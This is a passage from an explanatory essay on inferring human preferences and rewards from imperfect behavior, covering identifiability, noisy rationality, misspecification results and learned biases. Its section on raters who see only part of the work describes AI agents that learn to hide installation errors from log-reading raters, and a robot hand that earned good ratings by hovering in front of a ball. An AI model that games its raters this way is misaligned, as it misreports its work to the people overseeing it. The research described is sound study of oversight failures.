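But the friend's explanation does too. The tempted person succeeds in the shop and fails in the kitchen, which is the success rate they would get by flipping a coin. A rule that people are better than chance at getting what they want excludes anyone whose weaknesses are as strong as their resolutions. One participant in the discussion also pointed out that if people are unknowingly making a terrible future more likely, a machine that relied on this rule could infer that they want that future.

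Another reader proposed using obvious examples. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to rule out any reward under which he wanted to stab himself. Armstrong agreed that facts like this eliminate many rewards, but replied that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that someone who kept adding examples until only the right reward was left would in effect be writing it by hand. Neither proved his case, and the theorem doesn't settle how many such examples a machine would need, so that question remains open.

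### Evidence from brains, speech and evolution

Two people with the same policy can have different brains, so examining their brains might reveal what their behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which only four tens could beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

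If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the researcher knows that a variable labeled "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Neurons in a human brain have no labels, so to decide that some activity represents a desire and not a belief or a habit, a researcher needs an account of what a desire is. That account was already missing when the researcher had only behavior to study.

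Knowing an agent's complete algorithm is not always enough to determine its reward function. Armstrong describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press another until the outsider flips it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, perhaps it wants to press the second and the switch lets it do so, or perhaps the switch changes what it wants. Human brains contain far more structure than this agent, so the example does not show that knowing their mechanism would also be insufficient.

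What people say they want is also behavior, so it is already part of the policy. If the person with the chocolate says, "I wish I hadn't eaten that," a planner that outputs the policy outputs that remark too. The remark is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. That assumption is often sensible, but people also say such things out of politeness or guilt.

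One reader suggested using evolution to resolve the button example by asking which behavior increases the agent's biological fitness, since whatever reduces it is probably damage. Christiano had already rejected this answer. He thought the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimizes is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. Someone who uses contraception is not making a mistake about what they want. Evolution may help explain why people have certain biases, but it cannot define which of their tendencies are biases.

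### Normative assumptions

People regularly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Almost everyone would say that the digits of a social security number should not affect the price someone pays for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behavior. A machine would need some of them too, for example, that a certain kind of statement is sincere or that a certain kind of choice is a mistake.

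They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise. In terms of probability, the missing premise is a prior over planners. The probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), the left side has no value, so observing the policy cannot make one reward more probable than another.

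*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the result as one reason researchers generally can't identify rewards robustly from demonstrations. When a reader accused Armstrong of rejecting inverse reinforcement learning altogether, he answered that he wanted to make it work and was looking for a way around the problem.

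## What must be assumed to learn preferences from imperfect people

A machine that learns people's preferences from their behavior must assume something about how preferences lead to actions. The most common assumption is that people try to get what they want and that their mistakes are random.

### Random mistakes

Researchers call this model noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, which includes the future rewards it makes possible:

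P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / (sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions)

The number β measures consistency. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always take the best action. For two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β × (value of A − value of B)

Suppose β is 1 and someone chooses tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. The logarithm of the odds is 1, so tea is worth one unit more to them than coffee. If they always chose tea, a researcher would know that they prefer it but not by how much. Random mistakes can therefore be informative, just as reports in the wrong order reveal the size of the sensory noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that when a machine has the right model of a person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes helps it infer rewards and sometimes hinders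 it.

Systematic mistakes cause more trouble than random ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If this person smokes on 19 of 20 occasions, the log odds of smoking are about 2.9. A researcher who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 would conclude that the person values smoking 2.9 units more than not smoking, and further observations would make the researcher more certain. The model also predicts the person's behavior well, so checking its predictions would not reveal the error.

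Short-sightedness has a similar effect. In one simulated grid in *Human irrationality*, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a second one is too far away to notice. A noisily rational person would take that path only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one, so a machine that assumes noisy rationality overestimates the nearby reward. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

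### Which errors in the model are harmless

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors distort the inferred reward. An error in β only changes the reward's units, because doubling β in the formula for two options halves every inferred difference in value.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which other errors are harmless. If the machine only needs to find the policies that are best for the person, it can safely assume noisy rationality for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The smoker doesn't qualify, because the action they take most often is the one they regret. If the machine must also rank all the other policies correctly, the only harmless error in the noisy rationality model is a wrong β. If the machine instead assumes that people act optimally,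 no error is harmless.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that however small the mistake in the discount factor, the error in the inferred reward can be about 0.5 on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. In 2022 they had presumed that a slightly wrong factor would make the inferred reward only slightly wrong.

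An example shows how this happens. Suppose the researcher assumes a factor of 0.90 and the real one is 0.91. Take any reward function that fits the person's behavior, and add two rewards: +900 for entering a certain room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a factor of 0.90, the two cancel:

900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0

The researcher's model therefore predicts the same behavior with or without the two added rewards, so the data cannot rule them out. With a factor of 0.91, their sum is −10 for each visit to the room. If all the other rewards are around 1, a machine that plans with the correct factor will go far out of its way to avoid the room. If the two added rewards had the opposite signs, it would go far out of its way to visit. A mistake about how actions change the world can cause the same kind of error.

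These are worst cases, and the example needs rewards hundreds of times larger than the ones that matter. A researcher can exclude such rewards in advance, but Skalse and Abate point out that this helps only if the true reward is still among those allowed.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too proved a worst-case result. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts but have a reward very different from the one the researcher infers. But this person would be strange. They might especially like turning a steering wheel by exactly 31.4 degrees, the angle that happens to be in the data, and treat 31.3 and 31.5 degrees normally.

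For less contrived people, Hong and colleagues proved that the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × (average divergence between the person's behavior and the model's predictions)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and c measures how sharply an action's probability changes with the reward. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The proof requires that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward, has a single smooth peak. Roughly speaking, making chocolate more rewarding must never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. The researchers found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

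They also tested the idea with ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. The volunteers failed to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position using models that mixed the imitation with near-perfect play. The more imitation a model contained, the more accurate the inferred position was.

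Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and that its measure of distance between rewards is misleading. A tiny reward and its exact opposite are close by that measure, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. The experiments also had only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad, which ruled out large rewards that cancel. The two sets of results are compatible because an imperfect model of a person can be good enough when the researcher already knows the form of the reward, but is not guaranteed to be when the reward could be anything.

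### Learning the mistakes from tasks with a known goal

A researcher could try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A machine that assumed the student overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

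Shah and colleagues simulated people who moved through mazes containing seven squares with positive or negative rewards. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged how often their moves would fail. Each type also had a version with random mistakes, for twelve types in all. For 7,000 of 8,000 examples, the researchers gave a neural network the rewards along with the behavior, and the network learned how that type of person plans. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards for the remaining 1,000 examples until its output matched the observed behavior.

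In another version, no rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the researchers then adjusted the network and the rewards together. The table compares these methods with two fixed assumptions. The middle column shows how much a machine earned by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the twelve types. The last column shows how well each method predicted the perfect planner's moves when the walls had changed.

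| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that people are optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assume that people are noisily rational | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, from a random start | 3% | 72% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result in practice. With no assumption about rationality, the network learned a planner and a reward that together predicted behavior better than any other method, but the reward was almost worthless. Starting from a perfect planner fixed this, because training then led to an explanation in which people roughly pursue their goals.

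The drawback of learning the biases was that the network could only approximate the planning. For the perfect planner, exact calculations earned 98 percent of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87 percent. Exact calculations that assumed optimal planning even beat this network for every biased type that made no random mistakes, but they did very badly for some types that did. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. That conclusion partly reflects the networks of 2019, and better ones could overturn it.

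However good the network is, the method assumes that a person plans in the same way in tasks with known rewards as in the others. This may be false, since people may have different habits for different activities. The method also assumes that the known rewards are right. In a simulation they are right by definition, but people who earn points may also care about being correct, as in the dot-counting experiment, and so respond less to differences in points. If a researcher treated the points as the whole reward, the network would learn that people underreact to rewards, and would apply this error to tasks where the reward is unknown.

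### False beliefs

People who plan well can still act against their own interests if they believe something false. Evans and colleagues built a model that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from a person's route to lunch. They assumed that a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 to someone and a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 16. When the donut shop is 3 steps away and the cafe 5, the donut's discounted value is 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal's is 16/6 = 2.7, so the person sets out for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut's value is 10 and the meal's, now 2 steps away, is only 16/3 = 5.3, so the person goes in. Someone who foresees this temptation might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

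In one test, the model received three outings in which the same person ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. It gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the cafe. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as a random mistake. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 percent chose the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points.

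False beliefs add another explanation for the detour. If it passes a noodle shop that is closed, the person may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The more certain they were that the shop was open, the more strongly the route suggests that they like noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of how much they like them. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes in their own words, mistaken beliefs were among the most common explanations, and the model's three most plausible explanations matched the ones people gave. The model's interpretations of simple behavior are therefore much like people's, but both could be wrong about the person, and Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a standard other than human judgment.

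In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied false beliefs about how actions affect the world. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, trying to land between two flags. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could estimate the physics under which each player's moves would have been close to optimal. The best-fitting physics was slower than the real game's. The researchers then used it to infer where a player was trying to go, and fired whichever thruster would take the craft there in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a 7-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

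A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly might also look like someone who believes the game is slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may also know the real physics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The distinction hardly matters for helping someone land, but it does matter for claims about what people believe.

In a simulated maze, Reddy and colleagues also tested whether fitted beliefs help to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated person had false beliefs, a standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed. They recovered the reward accurately when they first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Learning beliefs and reward together from the same behavior worked better than guessing but much worse than this two-stage method.

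Even with a known reward, a single task was not enough to identify a person's beliefs. Someone who always walks toward one goal might believe that every step leads straight to it. Tasks with different goals rule out that explanation, because one set of beliefs has to explain the behavior in all of them.

### Raters who see only part of the work

False beliefs also affect how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two pieces of an AI system's work and choose the better one. Developers then train the system to produce work that people would choose. The standard analysis assumes that raters are noisily rational and see everything. Under those assumptions, their choices determine the value of every piece of work, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best.

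*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of the work. In its example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

Suppose the rater values a success at 0, a hidden failure at −4, and a failure with a visible error at −3. If the rater thinks a silent log has a 50 percent chance of hiding a failure, the log is worth −2. This is better than −3, so the agent learns to hide its errors. If the rater puts the chance at 90 percent, the log is worth −3.6, and training no longer favors hiding errors. With these values, the agent's behavior changes at 75 percent. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this task, the behavior switched where their theory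 predicted.

If the rater is too suspicious, an agent may fill the log with details that nobody wants, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues proved that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must make the rater overestimate the work more than the truly best policy would, or give up some real value to avoid being underestimated.

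Even developers who knew exactly what raters believed could only partly correct for those beliefs. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. A rater who considers the two cases equally likely reveals only the average of their values. Adding 10 to the value of one case and subtracting 10 from the other changes none of the rater's choices, yet a machine that learned the altered values might always suppress errors. Correcting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the reward ambiguous.

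Lang and colleagues proved that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more reassuring than the results about discount factors, partly because raters judge whole pieces of work, so rewards for separate steps that cancel out don't affect the total. But the guarantee weakens if two outcomes look almost the same to the rater.

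Nobody can list what a rater believes about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs by a smaller number of features. In their example from 2017, a simulated robot hand got good ratings by hovering in front of a ball, because raters watching a video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball. If developers know what the raters believed, they can credit the rating to grasping instead of hovering.

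Suppose a rater values a grasped ball at g and a hand near the ball at n. From the front, the rater believes both are true and gives a rating of 5, so g + n = 5, which many pairs of values satisfy. In a video from the side, the rater sees a hand near the ball but not holding it. If that earns 0, then n = 0 and g = 5. More generally, Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the rater's beliefs about different observations can reproduce every combination of features possible in the environment.

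Lang and Forré also proved that the developers' list of features can differ from the rater's, as long as a linear formula can translate the developers' features into the rater's in a way that fits the rater's beliefs, and the developers' own model leaves no ambiguity. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models could supply such a list. This remains a proposal, and developers would still have to know that the AI model's representations include what raters believe and not only what is true.

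### How far the comparison with perception goes

The two problems have corresponding parts.

| Part | Perception | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the person expects | Prior | Beliefs about the world |
| What evidence the person gets | Measurement and likelihood | What the person or rater sees |
| What the person cares about | Loss function | Reward function |
| How the person decides | Minimizes expected loss, by assumption | Planner, often unknown |
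| What the researcher can vary | Sensory noise, stimuli, payment | Environments, tasks with known rewards, the rater's view |

Researchers have drawn narrower comparisons themselves. Skalse and Abate liken inverse reinforcement learning to the study of revealed preferences in psychology and economics, citing a 2011 paper by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis. Rothkopf later worked with Niehues and Straub on inferring people's losses from their movements, so at least one researcher has worked on both problems. Hahn and colleagues mention research on identifiability in economics and systems biology, but say its results do not directly apply to Bayesian models of cognition.

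A perceptual judgment is a one-step decision whose reward is the negative of the loss. Different combinations of prior and loss can produce the same judgments, and the same is therefore true of the beliefs and rewards behind the behavior of any agent that maximizes expected reward.

Noisy rationality can help distinguish explanations that would otherwise fit a person's behavior equally well. The two people with the rain ticket would pay the same prices after every barometer reading, although one of them values money more when it rains. If both are noisily rational, that person's choices are about 27 percent more sensitive to price after a low reading than after a high one, because more of their expected value is at stake. The other person's choices are equally sensitive after both. An experimenter could use this difference to tell the two people apart, but only by assuming that β is the same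 after both readings.

The perceptual theorems succeed, despite the impossibility result, because they assume more about how people decide. Hahn and colleagues assume that observers minimize expected loss, and that the loss is a power of the error. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner and any reward. With the same freedom, perception would be just as ambiguous. Someone who wants to make large errors, but always does the opposite of what they want, would give the same reports as someone who tries to be accurate. Testing them at two or more noise levels would not tell them apart. Perception researchers rule out the first person by assuming that participants try to be accurate, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Similarly, Amin and Singh could recover an agent's rewards because they assumed that the agent chooses optimally.

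The experimental remedies are only loosely analogous. Varying the noise or the environment helps because one explanation must then fit several conditions, but how much it helps depends on what the researcher assumes about the decision rule. Paying people for accuracy resembles a task with a known reward and has the same weakness, since people may care about more than the payment.

The resulting errors also tend to differ in kind. In the orientation example, a researcher who assumes the wrong loss will misjudge how common the person expects each orientation to be, and possibly which ones they expect more often, but will still be right that the person prefers small errors to large ones. In preference learning, a researcher can infer the exact opposite of the person's reward and so get their preferences backwards.

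A confounded reward can also do more damage than a wrong prior in a journal article, because a machine acts on the reward, whereas the published prior doesn't change which stimuli people see. An AI system that learns from raters searches for whatever earns the highest rating. When raters see only part of its work, that search can lead it to the cases where their beliefs are most mistaken.
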